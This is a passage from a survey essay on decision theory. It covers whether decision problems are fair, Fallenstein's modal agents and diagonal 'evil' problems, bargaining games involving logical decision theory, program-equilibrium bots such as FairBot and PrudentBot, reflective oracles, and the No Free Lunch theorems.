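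Yudkowsky's other reply is that people will always have reasons to predict each other, so it would be strange to treat every problem in which they do so as rigged. A defender of CDT might object that we choose in order to bring about effects, so rewarding people for their predicted choices is as arbitrary as rewarding them for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a case from Parfit in which you are stranded in the desert, and a driver who can read your face will rescue you only if he expects you to pay him $100 once you are home. The rescue costs him $20 in food and gas. He has no views on rationality and is just trying not to lose money. I find this a convincing reason to include *some* predictors, but it doesn't determine which ones.

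Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. They think there may be a theory that does at least as well as every rival on fair problems, if someone can find a satisfactory formal definition of fairness. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem on which FDT loses.

In their game that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona's copy, the outcome depends only on what the player does. The game is therefore fair by their own definition, as long as Fiona's beliefs are accurate, so they have to appeal to intuition to call it unfair.

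There is no consensus on where to draw the line. The LessWrong user Vaniver, commenting on jaek (2019), *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, calls this one of his biggest open questions in decision theory and has doubts about problems in which other agents can read the source code of one's decision theory.

Philosophers have had similar trouble when they try to make comparisons fair by comparing only people who had the same opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions, and thinks this distinction answers the objection that followers of CDT end up poor in Newcomb's problem. He then presents a new problem in which, he argues, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies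 that his central example could describe any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well in all four. So people who agree that a fair comparison requires equal opportunities can still disagree about whether the opportunities in a particular problem are equal.

### The agent who knows what every choice pays

Yudkowsky argues that no other agent can systematically outperform one he calls Gloria on decision-determined problems. On any such problem, each possible choice has a fixed expected payoff that is the same for everybody. Gloria knows these payoffs and makes the choice with the highest one.

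Given Gloria's knowledge, this is correct, but she can't always have that knowledge. Suppose she faces Skalse's two boxes, and the opaque one is filled according to what her method permits. Whichever box her method recommends, the other pays more. She would know this and take the other, contradicting herself, so no agent fits Yudkowsky's description on this problem.

But the problem is decision-determined, because the rule for filling the opaque box treats Gloria's method as part of the environment, not as a fact about whoever is choosing. In any such problem, an agent who had a true list of each choice's payoff would do as well as anyone could, but no single method has the right list for every such problem.

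### A formal definition of fairness

This argument depends on loose notions of a "method" and what an agent "knows". In *All of Benya_Fallenstein's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Benya Fallenstein recommends toy models with fully explicit mathematics, partly because they make clear which results require a problem to be fair. Fallenstein built such a model to test drnickbone's claim that every theory loses on some fair problem.

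A decision problem can be modeled as a program with a slot for an agent, which is also a program. The problem can run the agent to find out what it does. In Newcomb's problem, this happens twice, once to fill box B and once to work out the payment. The agent can't also run the problem, because the two programs would keep calling each other forever. Instead, the agent tries to prove things about the problem's source code.

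The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do. The symbol □ stands for provability, so □p means that PA proves p. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. PA is consistent, so ¬□⊥ is true, but PA can't prove it. The rules for reasoning about □ are called provability logic, or GL.

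The agent and the problem refer to each other, so we need to know that a solution exists. There isn't always one. For example, no sentence p can be true exactly when p is false. But a sentence p can be true exactly when PA *doesn't prove* p (p ↔ ¬□p, where □ means "PA proves"), and any such p is equivalent to "PA is consistent". The fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution whenever the sentence refers to itself only inside □. The solution is unique in the sense that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. The theorem also covers several sentences that refer to one another.

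Fallenstein can now define the terms:

- A *modal agent* is a list of sentences A₁, A₂ and so on, one for each act, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes act i. GL must prove that exactly one of them is true.
- A *modal decision problem* P is a list of sentences, one for each outcome from best to worst, with slots for the agent's sentences. GL must again prove that exactly one is true.
- A *modal decision theory* T is a list of sentences, one for each act, with slots for the problem's sentences. These slots may occur only inside boxes, because the agent can prove things about the problem but can't run it.

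If we substitute T into P and P into T, every circular reference passes through a box. The fixed-point theorem then implies that what a follower of T does on P, and what she gets, are uniquely determined. What she gets is V(T, P), except that the model has ranked outcomes instead of expected payoffs.

A problem is *extensional* if any two agents who take the same act get the same outcome. It is *provably extensional* if GL proves this:

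(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Here a and b stand for the acts of any two agents. The formula follows from simple logic if P mentions the agent's act only outside boxes, but it may fail if P mentions what PA can *prove* about the agent's act.

Whether Newcomb's problem is extensional, and so fair in this strict sense, depends on how the predictor makes her prediction. If she runs the agent's program and fills box B when the agent one-boxes, every one-boxer gets $1 million and every two-boxer gets $1,000, so the problem is extensional. Now suppose she fills box B only if PA proves that the agent will one-box. An agent who always one-boxes gets the million, because PA easily proves that she will. Another agent one-boxes if PA is consistent and two-boxes if it isn't. PA is consistent, so she one-boxes, but PA can't prove that she will, and she finds the box empty. Both agents one-box but only the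 first gets the million, so this version isn't extensional.

### The "evil" problem

Fallenstein's version of the diagonal problem works for any modal decision theory T and any number of acts and outcomes, as long as there are at least two of each. The agent gets the second-best outcome if she does what T recommends on this very problem, and the best outcome if she does anything else.

The first step is well defined even though T's recommendation depends on a problem that depends on that recommendation. T refers to the problem only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees that T recommends a definite act, B. The problem is then "do anything except B". A follower of T does B and gets the second-best outcome, while a rival who does anything else gets the best.

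The problem is also provably extensional. It compares the agent's act with B, and the agent's act appears in this comparison only outside boxes. The provability claims are all in the calculation of B, which is the same for every agent. So drnickbone was right, at least in this model. Every T loses on some fair problem, and no modal decision theory dominates the class of provably extensional problems.

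We can watch this happen to *modal UDT*, which Vladimir Slepnev devised. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the acts in order and checks whether PA proves that taking the act implies getting the outcome. It takes the first act for which there is such a proof, and if there is none at all it takes the first act on its list. (No real computer could do this, because the agent has to know when no proof exists.)

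Let the acts be going left and going right, in that order, and let the best outcome be $2,000 and the second-best $1,000. In the evil problem for modal UDT, a follower of modal UDT always does what modal UDT recommends, so PA proves that she gets $1,000 whatever she does. She first looks for a proof that going left implies $2,000. Since PA proves that she doesn't get $2,000, it would then also prove that she doesn't go left. But she would find the proof she was looking for and go left, so PA would have proved something false. Assuming that PA proves only truths, there is no such proof. By the same reasoning, there is no proof that going right implies $2,000. She then looks for a proof that going left implies $1,000, finds one, and goes left.

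She gets $1,000. An agent who always goes right, on every problem and for no reason, gets $2,000.

Fallenstein notes that this depends on whether we change the agent or modal UDT's recommendation. If we replace the follower of modal UDT with a different agent, the new agent may do better. But if modal UDT itself had recommended going right, its follower would still have received $1,000, because the problem would then have rewarded going left. Followers of XDT had the same defense in the previous section, and here too it may excuse the theory without making it dominant.

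### A true axiom for every problem

There is also good news for modal UDT. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem there is a true axiom that one can add to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the larger system, gets the best outcome anyone can get on that problem. (Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had already proved a version for agents that look only for proofs up to a certain length.)

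In the example, the axiom could be that anyone who goes left gets $1,000 and anyone who goes right gets $2,000. The axiom is true because the problem depends on what the *original* modal UDT does, and the original goes left. The improved agent again finds no proof that going left implies $2,000. But she can immediately prove from the axiom that going right does, so she goes right and gets the $2,000.

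The general proof works in the same way:

1. In an extensional problem, every act i has one true outcome f(i), whoever takes it. The new axiom lists these outcomes. The best outcome on the list is the best that any agent can get, since every agent has to take one of the acts.
2. Let i* be the first act on the agent's list that leads to this best outcome. Given the axiom, the agent can prove that taking i* implies getting it.
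3. The agent might stop earlier because she has found a proof that some act leads to something even better. But she would then take that act. The larger system contains only true axioms and so proves only truths, so she would really get the better outcome. Nobody can get it, so there is no such proof. For the same reason, she can't stop at an earlier act that seems to lead to the best outcome but doesn't.

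The theorem doesn't need a special list of answers for each problem. If it did, one could fairly object that it was cheating by giving the agent the answers. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A later improvement shows that, for each provably extensional problem, modal UDT does as well as possible with PA+n for all large enough n. In the example, PA+2 is enough, because it proves that the original modal UDT goes left, and the rest follows. The agent therefore needs only a strong enough proof system, and the axioms added to strengthen it assert only the consistency of weaker systems, so they give her no hints about the problem.

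The order of the quantifiers matters here. These two statements look similar:

- For every provably extensional problem P, there is an n such that modal UDT with PA+n does best on P.
- There is an n such that, for every provably extensional problem P, modal UDT with PA+n does best on P.

The first statement is true and the second is false. For every n, modal UDT with PA+n is a modal decision theory, so it has an evil problem of its own. A larger n would solve that problem, but the resulting theory would have another. Dominance requires the second statement, because a dominant theory must do best on every problem in the class.

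The first statement does give us dominance over any *finite* collection of provably extensional problems. Each problem has a threshold beyond which every n works, so any n beyond the largest threshold gives us one version of modal UDT that works for the whole collection. This is a modest result, since a list of the right answers would score equally well. Modal UDT has the advantage that nobody has to work out the answers, but somebody still has to choose a large enough n.

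*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a forum post, describes a problem on which an agent called escalating modal UDT falls short. This agent moves to stronger proof systems as she goes along instead of using a fixed n. In the problem, one act yields 10 if a certain proof system is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other act always yields 5. The agent first looks for a proof that some act leads to 10, but she finds none because she can't yet prove that the system is consistent. She then looks for a proof that some act leads to 5, finds one straight away and takes that act. Moving to stronger systems doesn't help her, because she gives up on 10 before she reaches one that is strong enough. An agent who always takes the first act gets 10.

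### Did the rival choose better or only think longer?

Paul Christiano suggested that the usual standard is too harsh because it requires a theory's followers to match rivals who have more time to think. A follower of UDT with ten years to compute can't be expected to match a follower of CDT with eleven. If she can do at least as well once she sees what her rival decides, she lost only because she was missing some information.

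Christiano applies this to drnickbone's problems in a reply printed among Fallenstein's comments. To win, the follower of CDT must work out what the follower of UDT would do, which means thinking for strictly longer. In Christiano's view, the problem is just a computational question that is slightly too hard for one agent and not for the other, so the winner knows something the loser doesn't but isn't wiser.

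*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version of this for the modal setting. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any modal decision theory T, provided modal UDT's proof system can prove which act T chooses and which outcome T gets. If T takes act i and gets outcome j, and the problem is extensional, anyone who takes act i gets outcome j. Modal UDT can therefore prove that act i leads to j. It checks outcomes from best to worst, so it takes act i unless it has already found an act that leads to something at least as good.

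This seems a reasonable standard for judging how well a theory uses what its followers know, but it is much weaker than dominance, and I have two reservations about it.

A rival can beat modal UDT without thinking longer than it does. The agent that always goes right wins on modal UDT's evil problem without thinking at all. That win is luck, and the agent will do badly on other problems, but one such win is enough to refute a claim of dominance. Telling modal UDT only that this agent goes right would not help much, because modal UDT would still need a reason to conclude that going right leads to a better outcome.

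The other is that the problem can depend on what an agent chooses after seeing her rival's answer. An example from the same discussion is based on Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $1,000. The probability that box B holds $1 million is the probability that a follower of UDT one-boxes *after being told that the follower of CDT two-boxes*. If the informed follower of UDT one-boxes with probability p, she gets an average of p × $1,000,000 from box B and (1 − p) × $1,000 from box A. The total is highest when p is 1, so she has good reason to one-box, and she gets $1 million. The follower of CDT then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The follower of UDT can't gain by copying that choice, because box B would then be empty.

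This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires modal UDT to prove the rival's outcome as well as her act. Consider a version without probabilities, in which box B is full if modal UDT, using a given proof system, one-boxes. Suppose this system proved that the rival gets $1,001,000 by two-boxing. Modal UDT would then have a proof that two-boxing leads to the best possible outcome, so it would two-box. Box B would be empty, and the system would have proved something false. So we can tell modal UDT what the rival does, but no system that proves only truths can also prove that she gets $1,001,000 by doing it.

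Christiano had also hoped that an agent could escape by randomizing in a way that can't be observed within the problem. Fallenstein pointed him back to drnickbone's numbered boxes, where randomizing doesn't help.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

If we can excuse a theory's failure when the agent has too little time to think, perhaps the definition of fairness should include limits on computation. Agent Simulates Predictor, a well-known variant of Newcomb's problem, is a good test of this idea. The predictor has a modest computer, while the agent has a much more powerful one and can fully simulate the predictor before she chooses.

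If the agent simulates the predictor, she learns what it forecast and therefore what is in box B. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more whatever she has learned, so she takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can infer from a short argument that an agent who reasons this way will take both boxes. It therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent whose entire program is "take box B" gets $1 million, because even a weak predictor can read a one-line program.

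The agent here loses because she can compute so much, whereas modal UDT loses on the evil problem because its proof system is too weak, and a stronger system solves that problem. Giving this agent a faster computer would not help, and taking hers away might. To deal with her case, a rule that excuses agents for having too little computing power would also have to excuse them for having too much.

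Christiano's standard doesn't help either. Suppose we tell the powerful agent that the simple one took box B and got the million. She learns nothing from this about her own box B, because the predictor made a separate forecast for her. The theorem in the modal setting relied on the same act bringing everyone the same outcome, which is no longer true. If the powerful agent decided to one-box after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, she might well find the box empty.

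So Agent Simulates Predictor is not extensional, and the strict definition excludes it. Some agree with excluding it, and expect any theory that does well on such problems to do worse on others. Others would include it, and think a good theory could handle it, for instance by recommending that the agent settle on one-boxing before she looks at the simulation, in a way simple enough for the predictor to verify. They suspect that people call the problem unfair just to avoid solving it. One of them argues that if one theory does well on these problems and another does well on the rest, we could combine them into a theory that tells the agent to first work out which kind of problem she faces. That might work for two known kinds of problem, but there would be an evil problem for the combined theory too.

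More computing power wouldn't prevent every failure outside the extensional class. Fallenstein describes a problem in which going right always pays a middling amount, say $5. Going left pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent won't go left, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that simply goes left gets $10. Modal UDT with PA goes right and gets only $5, even though it can search through all possible proofs. It can prove that if it went left, there would be a proof that it doesn't go left, and so going left would pay nothing. The proof is valid, but only because modal UDT never goes left. The payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent, and this can lead an agent that uses PA to reason about itself to choose badly.

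I think excluding such cases is fine for proving a theorem, but it is a serious drawback for finding a theory worth following. Any real predictor finds some people easier to read than others. Parfit's driver relies on the fact that his passenger can't lie convincingly, and he may leave a passenger in the desert who would certainly pay but looks dishonest. A strict rule would exclude this case too, even though it was Yudkowsky's best reason for thinking that prediction belongs in decision theory at all. A looser rule that let payoffs depend on how easy an agent is to predict would keep the case. But it would also allow a predictor who pays $1 million to anyone with a very short program, which is hard to distinguish from paying people for the theory they follow.

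## What if the problem contains another decision maker?

In the problems so far, the other party forecasts the agent's choice and then applies a fixed rule. In a negotiation, both sides want something, and each has to work out what the other will do. They may follow the same decision theory.

### The symmetrical ultimatum game

The LessWrong post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a simple bargaining game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The author assumes that a follower of logical decision theory (LDT), an umbrella term for theories such as FDT, UDT and TDT, knows the game and who her opponent is.

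A follower of LDT gets $9 against a follower of CDT, because she names $9 and he settles for the remaining $1. But two followers of LDT have at most $10 to share and are in identical positions, so each can expect at most $5. If a rock with "$9" painted on it takes the place of one of them, the number on the rock won't change, so the remaining follower of LDT does best to name $1, and the rock gets $9.

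The author extends this to any agent X by asking what X does against the rock:

- Suppose X always names $1. In the game against X, the rock gets $9, while a follower of X gets at most $5 on average.
- Suppose X sometimes names more than $1. In the game against the rock, X gets nothing on those occasions, so X averages less than $1. An agent that always names $1 gets $1.

Either way, some rival beats X, so X does not dominate. The rivals aren't impressive, though, since two $9 rocks get nothing from each other and an agent that always names $1 never gets more than $1.

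Unlike in a diagonal problem, nobody in this game has to work out what X recommends and reward the opposite. The rock's demand is the same for everybody, and X recommends yielding to it only to get as much money as possible.

The author argues that a follower of LDT cannot always do as well as another agent by imitating it. An opponent who also follows LDT will yield to a $9 rock that nobody chose. But if the first player decides to act like that rock, or builds a robot that always names $9, the opponent will refuse, because he knows that she had other options.

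### Refusing some of the time

X could try to avoid the first kind of loss by yielding to the rock less often. This idea comes from the ordinary ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Ultimatum game*, another Arbital entry, describes a rule Yudkowsky suggested. A responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts every offer of $5 or more, and accepts lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If he offers $4, she accepts with 83% probability, so he averages $4.98 and she averages $3.32.

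Refusing every offer below $5 would also discourage low offers, but two people whose ideas of a fair share differed by a cent might then get nothing. According to the entry, nobody has formally derived a solution from the theory.

People seem to reject low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule prescribes. In one set of experiments reported in the entry, responders accepted $4 79% of the time and $1 only 20% of the time. A proposer who offered $1 would therefore average $1.80, compared with almost $5 under the rule.

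Mikhail Samin recommends the same policy against threats and fixed demands in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. In the symmetrical game, someone following this policy would accept a demand of $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. The table shows the calculation for each demand above $5, ignoring the small reduction that keeps the demander's average just below $5.

| Fixed demand | Chance that X yields | X's average payoff | Payoff from always yielding |
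|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $1 |

The rock now averages less than $5 against X, so it doesn't necessarily beat a follower of X in that game. But against the rock, X averages only about $0.56, while an agent that always names $1 gets $1. So the second half of the proof applies, as the game's author pointed out when a commenter proposed this policy as a solution.

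A compromise makes things worse. If X yields 80% of the time, the rock averages $7.20 against X, and X averages $0.80 against the rock, so X loses in both games. X must yield no more than 5/9 of the time to avoid losing the first game, but must always yield to avoid losing the second.

X may still gain from giving up the 44 cents. If people can see that demanding $9 earns them less than $5, they have no reason to build rocks that demand it. Suppose the problem starts earlier, when somebody who can predict X decides whether to build such a rock or split the money equally. X then gets $5, while an agent that always yields gets $1. Whether X's policy does better than always yielding therefore depends on whether the problem starts before or after the rock is built.

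Refusal may not deter everyone. One commenter on Samin's post points out that the person making the threat can reason the same way as the target. Each would benefit from a policy that ignores the other's policy, so the argument for standing firm applies to both.

The policy also requires an idea of what is fair. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* asks why a promise to reject less than $5 isn't itself a threat, given that carrying it out hurts both players. Some replies say it depends on whether the demand is fair, but another commenter argues that the payoffs alone can't determine what is fair. If Alice and Bob are dividing apples, Bob can double the utility he assigns to each apple without changing any of his choices, so comparing their numbers does not show who deserves more. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a responder who thought she was due $6 rather than $5 would accept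 $4 about 67% of the time instead of 83%.

Yudkowsky's rule also has an exception for nature. A farmer should not reject the "offer" of a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. Samin likewise says in the comments that one should swerve to avoid a boulder that nobody sent. The exception is sensible, but it means that a natural $9 rock gets $9 again. Another commenter notes that the exception gives people a reason to disguise their demands as boulders.

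### Is this game unfair?

The main objection is that an LDT follower's response to a demand depends on how the demand came about. She gives in to a demand for $9 from a natural rock but refuses the same demand from a player who chose it to exploit her. Two players can therefore make the same demand and get different payoffs. This would be unfair by Arbital's standard, because the payoff depends directly on a player's algorithm.

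This is a good objection to the original example, but it doesn't defeat the whole proof. The game against the rock is fair even in the strict sense, because the rock's number is always $9 and anybody who names $1 gets $1. An agent that sometimes refuses to name $1 against the rock therefore loses on a fair problem.

Some agents that always yield also lose on a fair problem. Suppose followers of X predict the other player's number and name whatever is left of the $10. Playing against one of them is a fair problem, because anybody who names $9 gets $9, whatever her reasons. But when two followers of X play each other, they have only $10 to split, so they average at most $5 each.

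The objection protects a theory that yields to every fixed demand but refuses the same demand from a player who chose it because the theory yields. This theory ties with the best rival against the rock, and the game against its own followers isn't a fair problem, so this proof doesn't rule it out. That doesn't make it dominant on fair problems, because Fallenstein's evil problem is fair and defeats every modal decision theory.

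The game's author thinks the objection makes the test too easy. He argues that if playing against a follower of LDT is not a fair problem, then LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent. Otherwise, calling LDT the best would be like calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it can beat all the tortoises. He proposes admitting an agent only if playing against that agent is an allowed problem. The two-case proof then works for every admitted agent.

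His reply seems right about what a general theory should be able to handle. If many people adopt a theory, they will often have to deal with one another. A commenter on *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* accepts that some games punish people for being too rational and calls this "just life when interacting with other agents".

But a theory's followers can meet in a fair problem too. One commenter suggests having each agent play against a copy of itself. An agent that doesn't randomize names the same number as its copy, so it gets the amount it names if that is $5 or less, and nothing if it names more. A follower of LDT would probably get $5, and the $9 rock would get nothing. This is a reasonable test of how well a theory's followers do against each other, but it doesn't show whether a rival would do better against them.

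### Programs that read each other's code

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies this game between programs that can read each other's source code, a setting called program equilibrium. One of its programs, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

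Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which says that if PA proves that a statement is true *if PA can prove it*, then PA proves the statement itself. Suppose PA could prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

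FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The second condition, which FairBot lacks, makes PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

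Even PrudentBot isn't best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues therefore also consider a narrower class of programs called *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards certain simpler programs, so it can't punish an opponent merely for how the opponent's code is written.

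This restriction isn't enough. If two modal agents X and Y behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

The same theorem implies the stronger result that no modal agent dominates any other that behaves differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, any payoff against a cooperating opponent is higher than any payoff against a defecting one, so X does better than Y against some modal agent. Swapping X and Y in the theorem shows that Y does better than X against another. PrudentBot, for example, does not even dominate CooperateBot.

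TrollBot responds to what a program would do against DefectBot, even if that program never meets DefectBot. This behavior is arguably fair in Arbital's sense, which allows payoffs to depend on policies, but it doesn't meet the stricter extensional standard.

A separate problem is that limited predictive power can prevent cooperation. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, but an opponent that relies on weaker proof systems can't prove this, so it can't prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate. When K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot.

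Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, and they do not conclude that all modal agents are equally good. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on which opponents are likely, so it supports at most the claim that PrudentBot does better on average. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there is a natural and useful definition of the best modal agent.

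### An oracle that may answer at random

Even if no agent can do best against every other agent, we might still want agents to form accurate beliefs about each other. They can't always do this by simulation, because programs that simulate each other never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposes a way around this using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can consult about one another, including about programs that consult the oracle themselves.

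A program asks the oracle whether another program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. (For a program that might never finish, the oracle also has some freedom over how to count the missing probability.)

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example that shows why the oracle needs this freedom. A program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so if the oracle returns yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

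If q is more than one half, the program is more likely to output 0, so the oracle should always say no, which would make q zero. If q is less than one half, the oracle should always say yes, which would make q one. The only consistent value is one half. The program then outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Because of this randomness, programs can't use the oracle to determine a probability exactly. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the oracle avoids diagonal arguments this way. Drnickbone's predictor, who puts the money in box 1 when all the boxes are equally likely to be chosen, could not rely on such an oracle to recognize an exact tie.

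The oracle helps with an old problem about learning. A Bayesian agent can learn another player's strategy if her initial beliefs give it positive probability, a condition called a *grain of truth*. But if the other player is also learning, his strategy depends on his beliefs about hers. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for agents with beliefs about that class.

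This is easy for some small classes. One such class, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains players who cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If you expect to face such a player, your best strategy is another of the same kind. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy may no longer be in the class.

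Leike and colleagues instead use the class of all environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can generate, which includes every computable environment. They prove that an agent who spreads her beliefs over the whole class can use the oracle to find a best policy. To choose between two acts, she asks the oracle which is worth more and takes that one. The oracle may answer at random only if the acts are equally good, so either answer is fine. Since a program with access to the oracle can carry out her policy, she and other such agents can be part of one another's environments.

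No real computer has a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its guesses about the oracle's answers so that they converge on the true ones. Nobody can tell in general how long to wait before a guess is accurate enough.

The theory's guarantees depend on what the players know. If they know the game and each other's policies, every computable game has a Nash equilibrium in limit-computable policies, meaning that each policy is optimal given the others.

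Bayesian agents who don't know the game may never learn to play it well, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players repeatedly choose a side of a penny. The first wins if they match and the second wins if they don't. The first plays heads, heads, tails over and over, while the second always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's choice, but he is almost certain that any change would leave him with nothing forever, so he never tries. The first player could also win every round, but a similar belief keeps him from changing.

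Thompson sampling avoids this trap. An agent using it picks an environment at random according to her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. This makes her explore enough to correct unfounded fears.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not formulate or prove a solution to the original grain-of-truth problem entirely correctly. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed that problem in 1993 for Bayesian players who know which game they are repeating. The new paper solves it under a weaker condition than having the true environment on the list of possibilities. It is enough that a player's beliefs never give zero probability to something that could really happen, and that her best strategy is in the class. Bayesian players then come close to a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game.

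For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues require the true environment to have positive probability and use Thompson sampling. They prove that some limit-computable strategies work for any computable game with a given number of players. For any positive margin ε, the probability that a player could gain more than ε by changing her strategy, given the others' strategies, approaches zero over time. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Leike and colleagues add that players may still respond badly in situations that never come up, because they can't learn about them.

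This is a strong result about learning, but it does not make these strategies dominant. Suppose a player who uses Thompson sampling plays the symmetrical ultimatum game repeatedly against the $9 rock. She eventually learns to name $1 almost every time, which is the best response to the rock, and the rock earns nearly $9 a round. Two such players facing each other in identical positions can expect at most $5 a round each, so the rock does better against her than another player like her would.

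## Why do all methods tie when every problem has a reversed counterpart?

The arguments so far show that each theory does worse than a rival on some problem. A theory could lose on all of these problems and still do best on average. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no search method can do best on average if every possible problem counts equally, because whatever a method gains on some problems, it loses on the rest.

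### What the theorem averages

Suppose you want to find water and can learn what lies under a spot only by drilling there. Wolpert and Macready's model has a finite number of spots, called points, and each point has one of a finite number of values. A search problem assigns a value to every point. With n points and k values there are kⁿ problems, so three points that can each be wet or dry make eight problems. A search method is a rule for picking the next point to check, given the values found so far. The searcher knows nothing else about the problem.

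The score can be anything that depends only on the values she finds and their order, such as the best value after ten checks or the number of checks before she first strikes water. Checking the same point twice counts as one check. By the theorem, every method produces any given sequence of values on the same number of the kⁿ problems. All methods therefore have the same average score across those problems, including picking points at random.

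The proof works by counting. In the example, whichever point the searcher checks first is wet in four of the eight problems and dry in the other four. Suppose it is wet. The four remaining problems include every combination of wet and dry at the other two points, so whichever she checks next is wet in two problems and dry in two. Her findings therefore don't help her predict the points she hasn't checked. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that with n points and k possible values at each, kⁿ⁻ᵐ problems fit the results of the first m checks, and each value occurs at any given unchecked point in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them.

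It follows that, over all possible landscapes, you do equally well at finding the highest point whether you keep moving to the highest neighboring point or to the lowest. Climbing seems more sensible, but the two methods tie because in most of these landscapes the height of a point is no guide to the height of its neighbors.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives a stranger example, about prediction. Two scientists have the same data and the same list of prediction methods. Each holds back some of the data and checks how well the methods predict it. One then adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the one that did worst. The two scientists predict equally well when their results are averaged over every way the unseen cases could turn out. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the second procedure. But preferring the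 first requires some assumption about the world, and he says that nobody has yet stated that assumption formally.

The theorems don't imply that all problems are equally likely. Wolpert uses the equal weighting as a tool for proofs and says he isn't recommending it. How well a method does in practice depends on how well it matches the problems people actually have.

But Wolpert and Macready point out that a searcher who knows the real weights are unequal must also know *how* they are unequal and pick her method accordingly. A method that exploits smooth landscapes is no use on landscapes with some other structure. If one averages over all possible weightings instead of all possible problems, every method ties again.

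### A prize in one of three boxes

Much smaller classes of problems can have the same property. Suppose that one of three boxes contains a prize and the other two are empty. We call the problem 100 if the prize is in box 1, 010 if it is in box 2 and 001 if it is in box 3. The searcher opens boxes until she finds the prize. Every box she opens before then is empty, so a method is just an order in which to open the boxes. The table shows how many boxes she opens with each order.

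| Order | 100 | 010 | 001 | Average over all three | Average over 100 and 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1-3-2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2-1-3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2-3-1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-1-2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3-2-1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

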